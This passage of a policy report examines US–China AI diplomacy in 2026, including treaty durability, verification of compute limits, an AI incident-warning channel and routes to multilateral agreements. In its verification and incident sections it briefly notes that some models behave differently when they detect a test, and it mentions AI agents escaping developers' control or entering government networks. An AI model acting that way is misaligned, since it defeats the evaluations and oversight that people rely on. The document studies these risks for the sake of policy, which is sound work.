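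Bessent gave the main reply on 20 November, arguing that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A trade would also be hard to reverse, because the United States could not recover chips it had shipped if China stopped sharing test results after a dispute. And if Washington made a concession in return for safety promises once, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next promise until it received another concession, even for measures that also protect China.

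The chips Washington is willing to sell may not be worth much in such a trade. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, is the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips. To interest Beijing, the United States would probably have to offer something better, but lawmakers in both parties are already pressing for a harder line on China. Bessent could not make that offer alone, because the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. He has acknowledged differences with its secretary, Howard Lutnick, though he later played them down.

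Rented computing power would suit a trade better than chips. An American-controlled data centre could give Chinese companies access while China kept its safety commitments and cut them off if China broke them. If the deal failed, the United States would lose much less than if it had sold chips. But the November rule restricted this kind of access, and Beijing might not want its companies to depend on computers that a rival could switch off.

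The events of 2026 suggest that China would accept a modest agreement without US concessions on chips. It accepted the incident channel days after Greer had ruled out such concessions, and Xi asked for more coordination on AI at a meeting held the day the new controls took effect. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, though Beijing has vowed to retaliate against such measures. Warnings about accidents benefit both sides and require little from either. A limit on training or releasing models would affect the balance of power, and China would almost certainly raise chips again when negotiating one.

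### Joint drafting or parallel announcements

The three sentences published in September are a small example of joint drafting. American officials proposed a channel, Chinese officials accepted it, and the two governments separately published nearly the same words. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also began as separate, identical drafts, so separate publication doesn't mean the drafting failed. But the treaty drafts set out duties in enough detail for other governments to propose amendments. The September sentences create a meeting and a telephone line, which leaves other governments little to work with.

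Short texts can still contribute to binding agreements. The single Sunnylands sentence on refrigerants helped produce the Kigali Amendment because the Montreal Protocol already had members, meetings and a procedure for amendments. The AI sentences have no such treaty to build on, and Kratsios's warning suggests that Washington does not want one.

In November, the two governments moved back towards parallel announcements. American officials reported the "minimum guardrails" and the military understanding, while a Chinese account reported the call for coordination. The two governments published no joint sentence on AI, even though they agreed on a joint declaration with Russia the same day. Some analysts think this suits Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, said Xi's goal in the year's summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". That may be too harsh on China when it comes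 to AI, because Xi asked for more coordination than Trump did, while Washington wanted to avoid wider rules.

They will have another chance at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen the presidents agreed to prepare an "action plan" for the relationship, which could include rules for the incident channel, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, does not expect "very big progress" in Miami. The presidents' most urgent business there will be the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

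## Whether Washington and Beijing could keep an AI agreement

If Trump and Xi write rules for the incident channel, in Miami or later, other governments will want to know how long the rules are likely to last. They have different reasons to doubt each country. American presidents have repeatedly and openly withdrawn from agreements, sometimes within a few years of a predecessor signing them. China seldom withdraws from an agreement, but it has rejected a binding ruling against it, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it is meeting its commitments.

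### How the United States joins and leaves agreements

A US president can make an international commitment in four main ways, which differ in how much congressional support they require. The table uses the categories in the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023).

| Form | Approval at home | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting (67 if all 100 vote) | In practice, the president | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
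| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses of Congress | Probably the president, unless Congress has restricted withdrawal by law | North American Free Trade Agreement |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | The president | Paris Agreement |
| Political commitment | None | The president | Iran nuclear deal of 2015 |

The first three forms are equally binding under international law. A political commitment creates no legal duty, though a government that breaks one may lose trust. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) argues that such non-binding deals increasingly overshadow the other forms. The three sentences on AI from September 2026 seem to be a political commitment, since neither government has called them legally binding.

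The Constitution explains how the United States makes treaties but not how it ends them. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by passing a law. Congress and the president shared the power during the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth presidents increasingly acted alone. Members of Congress sued when President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, but in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that only the president can withdraw from a treaty and that Congress cannot even require advance notice. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues instead that Congress should have a say in leaving even the Paris Agreement, on which it never voted.

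The requirement for a two-thirds Senate vote therefore makes it hard for the United States to join a treaty but does little to stop a later president from leaving it. In December 2023, Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. That restriction would also be invalid under the Justice Department's 2020 reasoning.

### Whether treaties last longer

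Treaties seem to outlast other American agreements. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* measured how long each of the 7,966 agreements in the US government's lists of treaties in force from 1982 to 2012 lasted. It used survival analysis and allowed for the president, the subject and the partner country. For a typical agreement, the estimated chance of ending within the study period was 15 per cent for a treaty and 50 per cent for an executive agreement.

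The lists did not show which executive agreements Congress had backed. Nyarko therefore assumed that presidents had made the shortest-lived ones, up to a tenth of the total, alone, and left them out. Treaties still lasted longer. Nyarko's explanation is that a Senate vote takes so much effort that only a president who means to keep a promise will seek one. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the gap between treaties and executive agreements barely changed with the president's support in the Senate. A treaty's risk of ending at any given time was about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's when presidents had little support there, and about 31 per cent when they had more.

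Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that an agreement's lifespan does not measure how seriously governments take it. A two-year deal to destroy a stockpile can be serious, and an obsolete treaty can remain in force because nobody bothers to end it. Presidents also probably choose treaties for promises that already have wide support. Only 1 per cent of the defence agreements in Nyarko's data were treaties, so the study offers little guidance on the kind of commitment a strict AI agreement would most resemble.

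A treaty can also last without working. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined 224 earlier studies of whether treaties had achieved their aims. Treaties on trade and finance mostly had, while those on security, human rights and the environment mostly had not. Enforcement provisions were the only design feature that seemed to help. Governments do not choose these provisions at random, so the finding is only suggestive, but it is a bad sign for an AI agreement with no way to respond to a breach.

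### What the United States rejected, kept and left

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small explosions and that the United States might one day have to test its ageing warheads. Senators would probably raise similar objections to a treaty limiting frontier AI, arguing that China might train models in secret and that the United States might come to need a capability it had given up.

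The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants in September 2022 with the votes of 21 Republicans. American chemical companies wanted it because they already made the substitutes. American AI companies could likewise support a treaty if it applied to their Chinese competitors a rule that American companies already had to follow.

American membership has been least stable in the Paris Agreement. The United States joined in September 2016, left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025), and it took effect a year later. A government that based its policy on American membership in 2016 would have had to change that policy three times in less than ten years.

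In 2015 the United States, China, Russia and three European powers agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Trump left the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* explains that he could do this alone because the deal was, in the prevailing view, a political commitment, and because Congress had left the decision on waiving sanctions to the president. Chinese officials helped negotiate the deal, so they have seen an American president leave an agreement that the other side was keeping.

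The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, but Trump ended it on his own authority in August 2019. He had a better reason this time, because Washington had accused Russia since 2014 of building a banned missile, and its NATO allies agreed. But American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, which suggests that the United States might drop a two-country AI agreement if a third country caught up.

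In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations and agreements, including the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. The country also completed its exit from the World Health Organization that month.

These cases are a biased sample, because people notice exits more than the thousands of agreements that stay in force. The United States is still in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. It also gave public notice of most of its exits. A partner that expects an exit can ask for a long notice period and avoid making concessions it could not reverse.

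### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 from January, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026). If every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would still need votes from 11 Republicans, about half the number of Republicans who voted for the Kigali Amendment. But the Senate can vote only on a treaty that the president submits, and Trump has shown no interest in submitting one on AI.

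Congress has more influence over domestic law. Its main proposal on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits, report safety incidents and assess catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer before the election, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as still "elusive". Bills not passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

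In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Hashim expects a stronger law early in 2027, perhaps with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Democrats would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Revell notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) that Trump keeps his veto, so they would also need his signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and Hashim's provisional count gave Democrats at most 261 House seats, 29 too few. Hashim thinks the midterm defeat could persuade Trump to sign, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

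A law would make an American promise to China on AI more reliable than a president's signature alone. Congress could, for example, require companies to report serious incidents to a federal agency and let the agency share warnings abroad. A later president could stop the warnings, but companies would still have to report incidents until Congress repealed the law. Biden's testing rule rested on an executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

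The new Democratic majority could also make a deal harder. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists investigations, spending fights and blocked nominations among its new powers. Democrats could use any of these against an agreement they thought too soft on Beijing. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) lists the political shift in Washington among the strains on the two countries' improved relations.

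### China's record

China has lost many disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) since joining in December 2001, and it usually changes the measure at issue. In 2018 James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reviewed 22 completed cases and found that China had taken some step towards opening its market in all but one. After it lost a case over rare earths in 2014, for example, it dropped its export quotas within months.

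The steps China takes to comply with WTO rulings are sometimes small or late. A WTO panel ruled in 2012 that China was discriminating against foreign payment-card companies, but Mastercard's Chinese venture did not get its licence until November 2023. In 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports again, this time through licences that it justified on security grounds.

China has done worse at reporting on itself. WTO members must notify each other of their subsidies, and China did not report any from its provincial and local governments until 2016, nearly 15 years after joining. This is a worrying precedent for an incident channel, which would depend on China volunteering bad news that no other government could easily find. (The United States has damaged the WTO in its own way. It has blocked appointments to the appeals body since 2017, and that body has been unable to hear cases since December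 2019.)

China rejected a ruling outright when it concerned territory. In July 2016 a tribunal under the Law of the Sea convention, which China ratified in 1996, decided a case brought by the Philippines. Its five arbitrators unanimously found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part, called the ruling "null and void" and has continued to enforce its claim with coast guard ships. Large powers often reject such rulings, as the United States did in 1986 when the International Court of Justice ruled in favour of Nicaragua. Neither country would therefore be likely to obey an outside tribunal on AI if it thought its security was at stake.

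China's record on arms treaties is mixed. It has accepted regular inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not refuse foreign inspectors on principle. But after it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, American officials found that a Chinese state company had sold a Pakistani laboratory about 5,000 magnets for uranium centrifuges. Under American pressure, China promised in May 1996 not to help nuclear plants that were not under international inspection.

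China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and, like the United States, has never ratified it. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state, accused China of a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing it could identify as a test. Either China broke a pledge and hid it for years, or the United States made a serious false accusation that China cannot easily disprove. Under an AI agreement, a country could likewise hide a training run or be falsely accused of hiding one.

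China has mostly refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons. When the Trump administration pressed it to join talks with Russia in 2020, Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its nuclear forces, which were more than ten times larger, to China's level. Chinese and American officials held one meeting on arms control in November 2023, and China suspended the talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. The declaration that Xi signed with Trump and Putin in November 2026 promises talks on reducing nuclear risks but not on the number of weapons. China has the same reason to reject an AI agreement that would freeze it in an inferior position. Its refusals to sign nuclear limits broke no promises, however, and may even show that it takes signatures seriously.

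### One-party rule

The case for trusting Chinese promises more than American ones is that nobody in Beijing can block them. No opposition party can win an election and withdraw from an agreement, no legislature will refuse consent, and Xi has led the country since 2012. Putnam's "involuntary defection", in which a government breaks a promise because domestic politics prevents it from keeping it, should therefore be rare.

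A promise by China is firm only while its leadership wants to keep it. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its way of life and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after 1997. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document with no practical significance, and Britain has judged China to be in breach of it since the crackdown of 2020. No Chinese court could have stopped the change, and few people in mainland China could safely criticize it.

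The central government also has less control than it appears to. In early 2003, officials in Beijing concealed the extent of the city's outbreak of SARS, then a new respiratory disease. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, exposed them in April, and the national leadership dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor. The manager of a Chinese AI laboratory would have similar reasons to hide a dangerous failure, and the leadership might learn of it too late to use the incident channel.

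Concealment seems a more serious problem for an AI agreement than open withdrawal. When an American president withdraws, the partner knows at once and can stop complying too. A hidden breach leaves the partner restrained while its rival is not, as happened for two decades with the Soviet biological weapons programme. American agencies also keep secrets, but journalists, courts, congressional committees and company staff give a foreign government more ways to learn of them than it has in China. China's partners therefore need verification more than America's do, while America's partners need terms that protect them if it leaves.

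### Control over the companies

A promise about frontier AI mostly concerns what private companies will do, and the American president has limited legal power to make them comply. According to the Congressional Research Service, a political commitment changes no domestic law, and on matters that belong to Congress, courts have generally put federal law above agreements a president made alone. Even a treaty often needs a separate law before courts will enforce it.

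The chemical convention shows how long that can take. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and American companies filed their first declarations in 2000. Congress also let the president refuse inspections on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Legislators would probably attach similar conditions to inspections of data centres, and other countries would then claim the same exceptions.

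Washington already has some of the powers it would need to keep an agreement. Biden based his reporting rule on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports of chips and models. California has gone further, with a state law that took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Those reports go to the state's emergency services office, which has no role in foreign policy.

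Chinese regulators have more direct control over companies than American regulators do. They can use the 2023 generative AI rules, the amended cybersecurity law and their power over licences, and they can sometimes act without a specific rule. In November 2020 they halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Beijing could probably make a leading AI company stop a training run within hours.

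China's central government may not want to enforce an agreement against AI companies, because local governments and ministries have invested in them. China's main AI rules also exclude models that a company uses only internally, and it would be hard for another government to confirm instructions given to companies in private. China could address this by publishing a rule that requires developers to report serious incidents, including those involving unreleased models. Neither China nor the United States currently has a national law that clearly requires such reporting for frontier AI.

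### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them and they are easier to count than software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting a data centre, reading each chip's unique identifier to check that every declared chip is present, and looking for tampering.

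Inspectors can compare the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips should need. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips that draw 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, for a total of 15 megawatts. If the site draws 24 megawatts, the extra 9 could run 6,000 undeclared chips. The method is much weaker for detecting small numbers of chips. Three hundred hidden chips would add 3 per cent, which could also be explained by the extra power needed for cooling in a hot week. An operator could hide more by running the declared chips slowly so that they use less power.

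Both checks need a site to inspect, but a government that wanted to cheat would more likely put its chips in an undeclared building. Satellites can spot large data centres by their construction, power lines and cooling, but a country could spread the work over smaller sites. Smuggling adds to the problem because nobody has a full list of the chips that have entered China illegally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore calls for monitoring the black market, including repair shops that might supply an unregistered cluster. It also suggests updating chips' built-in software to report their location, but only as a supplement to other methods. China would be suspicious of such an update. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

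Counting chips does not reveal how they are being used, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Researchers have suggested that data centres keep records of their work, so that inspectors could re-run random samples on a computer both sides trust and check whether the results match. But those records could contain a company's most valuable secrets. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability, so negotiators would have to lower any limit on chips regularly.

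Testing the models themselves would be closer to what governments care about. But a developer could submit a weaker version than the one it uses, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A digital fingerprint of the model's files would show whether two copies are identical, but not whether a stronger model exists elsewhere. Neither government would readily let the other test its best model, because anyone who obtained the files could copy it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors conducting a security audit may find it easy to confirm that thieves could not carry off the chips, but harder to confirm that nobody could steal the model.

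People may be the best source of information on hidden projects. Inspectors could interview the researchers, operators, equipment suppliers and cooling technicians that a large data centre needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that states would sign a strict agreement only when fear of AI was widespread, and that some insiders would then be worried enough to report cheating. That is plausible for American companies but less so for a Chinese laboratory, whose staff could face prison for revealing state secrets, unless the agreement let them speak to inspectors without punishment.

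### Promises that need little checking

| Promise | How the other government could notice a breach | Inspection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer messages on the incident channel | Nobody replies | None |
| Exchange testing methods | The documents do not arrive or do not work | None |
| Keep the most dangerous models off the public internet | Anyone can download and test them | None |
| Report serious incidents | Its own investigators find one that it was not told about | Some |
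| Test every frontier model before release | Company records or staff | Regular audits |
| Limit the computing power used in training | Undeclared chips or data centres | Extensive |

The more a government could gain by secretly breaking a promise, the more checking that promise needs. Neither side would gain much by ignoring a warning about a runaway agent that could damage its own networks. Sharing poor testing methods would also gain a government little, and the other side's engineers would discover the flaws when they tried them. A promise not to release dangerous models openly would be easy to monitor because open releases are public, though China would give up a lot by keeping it.

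The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may hold even though neither side can check it, because no president is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. A similar promise about conventional weapons would be less likely to hold, because removing human control could let an army act faster than its opponent.

Promises to report AI incidents are moderately hard to verify. A country can often detect an AI agent that has broken into its power grid, but not one that escaped inside a rival's laboratory and harmed nobody. The two governments could start by reporting incidents that cross a border, since each would have its own evidence of them. Once both had laws requiring companies to report internal failures, they could also exchange yearly counts of those failures, confirmed by independent auditors.

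## How a two-state AI text could become a multilateral one

AI incidents can affect countries outside the US–China channel. Australia did not learn until September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into one of its government portals in June, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Nothing that Trump and Xi have agreed would entitle Australia to a warning next time, so it would need some way to join the channel.

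### The case for starting with two

Two governments have fewer demands to reconcile than twenty. In the 1960s, America's allies held up one article on nuclear inspections for months, even though they were only commenting on the text.

The United States and China also do most of the AI development that a frontier AI agreement would govern. They account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Poleg based on a database of notable models. According to AI Safety in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, argued in May 2026 that only these two countries have the capacity and convening power to move other governments towards an effective system. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, similarly says they must "build the foundation for everyone else", but adds that some measures,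 such as better security at biological laboratories, will work only if every country adopts them.

A text that stayed between two countries would not hold for long if it restricted much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gives rough 2025 estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that a developer somewhere else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped. The first figure may now be too high. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Starting with a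 two-state text would therefore give the two countries time to recruit the others.

### How much computing power two states would cover

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. A limit that both governments enforced on their own territory would therefore cover about 82 per cent of that computing power, leaving about 18 per cent in all other countries.

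An older Epoch AI count, of large computer clusters in May 2025, would put the figure at 90 per cent. The two counts measure different things, so the lower figure does not show that computing power has spread. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States took 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but a smaller share of computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Inspectors there would have to count nearly twice as many chips per unit of computing power as the world average.

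*Smuggled chips* are one of several things that would reduce the 820 units the limit would cover. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick.) The true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If a third of China's 100 units belonged to owners who never declared them, the limit would cover about 787 units.

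*Chips abroad* matter because a chip's owner may be based in a different country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that large American companies often build data centres in other countries. Suppose they own 90 of the 180 units outside the United States and China. A rule limited to the two countries' territory would miss those 90. Extending it to their companies' operations everywhere would raise coverage from 820 units to 910, though host governments might resent giving Washington a say over data centres on their soil. The extension would add little on the Chinese side, because Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

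*Rented computing* is harder to detect. A Chinese laboratory that had reached its limit at home could rent capacity in a Malaysian data centre, and the 820 units would still appear fully covered. American export rules generally allowed such rentals, Epoch AI noted, until the Commerce Department tightened them in November 2026.

*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and alter, let people avoid a training limit altogether, because adapting a finished model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that developers around the world are increasingly building on Chinese open models because they perform well and cost little or nothing.

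Percentages can also mislead because, as MIRI's researchers point out, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 660,000 H100s are a third of China's computing power, China has about two million. If those two million are a tenth of the world's total, the 18 per cent outside both countries comes to about 3.6 million. These estimates cover different periods, so only the rough scale is reliable. A group of 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed can perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks. That is the most the MIRI draft would allow for training one model, and the uncovered 18 per cent would be enough for thousands of such projects.

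Equal coverage can still impose unequal burdens. China would probably reject a freeze at present levels because it would preserve an American lead of about seven to one. A common ceiling would make the United States give up far more than China would.

### Routes from two members to many

The oldest route is through the United Nations. Officials from both countries would agree on a text in private and each submit the same draft, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1967. Other delegations would propose amendments, the two sponsors would accept some, and the General Assembly would vote to commend the final text and invite countries to sign it. The drafters would probably avoid the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members decide by consensus and have not completed a treaty since the 1990s. They would also need the Trump administration to treat a security treaty as separate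 from the UN regulation it opposes.

Under a *treaty open to accession*, the United States and China would sign first, with a clause setting out how other states could join. The clause would have to specify whether the founders could refuse an applicant and whether newcomers could change the terms. This route is quicker, but newcomers get a finished text. If the founders made it a treaty in the American legal sense, it would also need the votes of 67 senators.

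Governments could instead *copy the agreement in pairs*, as navies did with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ten countries, including the United States and China, would need 45 agreements to give every pair a direct line (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If the other eight signed only with Washington and Beijing, 17 agreements would be enough, but 28 pairs would have no direct line, and these could easily include India and Pakistan.

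*Endorsement by the G20* would take the least legal work, but it would not be binding. The leaders could add a paragraph to their declaration in Miami this month, and Britain, which takes over the presidency in 2027, could ask members how they were applying it. In 2015, a weaker version of the American and Chinese pledge on commercial hacking appeared in a G20 declaration within two months. An endorsement would suit a White House that wants no new AI bodies, and it would bring in India and the European Union.

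The *Security Council* can bind every UN member. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it ordered all states to ban non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The permanent members worked on the draft for months before the elected members took it up. A similar AI resolution could require every state to keep the most dangerous models from criminals. It would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto, so Russia, France and Britain could each block it, but it would not need a vote in the US Senate. India objected in 2004 that the Council was making law for countries that had no seat on it, and India would object to an AI resolution for the same reason.

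The last possibility is *parallel uptake*, in which Washington and Beijing would agree on a technical annex with definitions, a reporting form and a list of contacts. China would take it to the WAICO Council, and the United States would offer it to the members of Pax Silica or the network of AI safety institutes. Neither power would have to join the other's organization. With a shared form, a ministry in Kenya and one in Japan could still understand each other's warnings, at least until one group amended its copy. The United States and China could reduce the risk of the versions diverging by promising to change the annex only together.

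Parallel uptake and a G20 endorsement best fit current American policy because neither creates a central authority. The United States is least likely to choose the UN route because that route would give third states the most influence over the wording.

### The incident channel as a candidate

The incident channel is the obvious text to try this with. However, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted, the two governments have not yet said who would staff it, what it would cover or what should follow a warning.

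The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident solved a similar problem. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet government announced it only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That summer government experts in Vienna finished a draft convention in less than four weeks, helped by voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published on the subject the year before. States adopted the convention in September, and it entered into force in October.

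**Defining an incident.** The convention covers accidents at listed kinds of facility that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material and could affect another country. An AI text could cover any event in which a system escapes its developer's control, or someone steals or misuses it, if the event affects or is likely to affect another country. Including likely effects would cover an agent that has escaped but not yet crossed a border.

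An AI agreement should list the incidents that countries must report, which would leave less to argue about than the convention's threshold. The convention covers releases that could have "radiological safety significance" for another state, and the country where a release happened decides whether it meets that test. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident and no government reported one. If the list in an AI agreement included any unauthorized entry into another country's government network, the United States would have had to report the Australian case, even though OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's personal records had been accessed.

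**Named contacts.** Each party to the convention names an authority and a contact point that answers at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list. The United States already has a suitable office, the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, but China would have to name a counterpart. The center has exchanged arms control notices with Moscow around the clock since 1988. It later began handling messages to and from dozens of other governments, which shows that an office two rivals set up for each other can serve many countries. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use it for cyber incidents as well.

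A channel for reporting AI incidents should set deadlines. The 1986 convention on nuclear accident notification requires only that states notify others "forthwith". Chernobyl's fallout took about two days to reach Sweden, whereas an AI agent can reach a Swedish computer in under a second. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers that sign it two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Those deadlines are short for regulatory reporting but long for an emergency, so states might be required to send a short message within six hours saying which system was involved, which networks it had reached and how to block it. A full account could follow within the European deadlines.

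A two-state AI agreement could become multilateral by admitting other states. Any state could join the 1986 convention, which needed only three parties to enter into force. China ratified it in 1987 and the United States in 1988. The two founders of an AI agreement could run the warning channel alone for a year, publish the form they used and the number of warnings they sent, and then admit any state that named a contact and required its own companies to report. Most new members would have no frontier developers, so they would receive warnings but seldom send them. They would have to give up much less than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required of third states.

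Under the convention, reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary, though the five recognized nuclear powers said they would do it. An AI text would probably have a similar gap, because Washington and Beijing would almost certainly want the same exemption for military AI, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous. Governments negotiated the convention quickly in 1986, after Chernobyl. No AI incident so far has frightened them as much, so an AI text may take longer.

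### Narrow subjects and a halt

| Subject | What a first text could require | What third states would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Prompt warnings | Warnings they cannot get now | Developers may hide failures |
| Nuclear command | A human decision before any nuclear use | A lower risk of war | Only nine states have the weapons, and all of them matter |
| Biological misuse | Tests of what models reveal about pathogens; checks on DNA orders | Protection from epidemics that start elsewhere | Sharing the tests can spread the knowledge |
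| Access by criminals and terrorists | Controls on the most dangerous models | Safer banks and power grids | Open-weight release |
| Superintelligence | A halt to large training runs | Protection from a possible catastrophe | Inspections everywhere and heavy economic costs |

Unlike a halt, agreements on the first four subjects are useful even if not everyone takes part. An incident network with forty members is useful without a forty-first, and a bank is somewhat safer if most developers control their most dangerous models. A halt fails if one country with enough chips stays out, so its founders have to compel the rest to join.

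The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must get written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips, running continuously at full speed, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

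The United States and China would make up the draft's first Executive Council. They would appoint the head of its technical body, could veto that body's decisions and would pay its regular budget. They could amend the agreement by themselves. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote. This would give the two drafters more control over amendments than the United States and the Soviet Union obtained in 1968. A country that stayed out would have no right to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project that could lead to it, whether or not the country running the project had joined. A member that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

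MIRI's researchers want few decision-makers because AI may change faster than a large conference can amend a treaty. They say the council might take in other powerful states. For Taiwan, they suggest an arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect the island's nuclear sites without treating it as a member. They concede that their plan would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist. The plan's powers to use force may be proportionate if a superintelligence really would kill everyone, as they fear, but a government that doubts the danger would see two rivals claiming a right to bomb its data centres. The researchers therefore propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building, including US–China hotlines. A hotline for AI incidents could be useful even to people who will never want a halt.

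### What specialists would put in a first text

American and Chinese specialists largely agree on starting small. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers exchanges on testing, a shared vocabulary and joint rehearsals for an AI emergency. Singer would begin with testing for extreme risks, including how to organize *red teams*, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He would not let either side share its methods for extracting sensitive data or specialized biological knowledge, and he rejects trading chips for safety promises.

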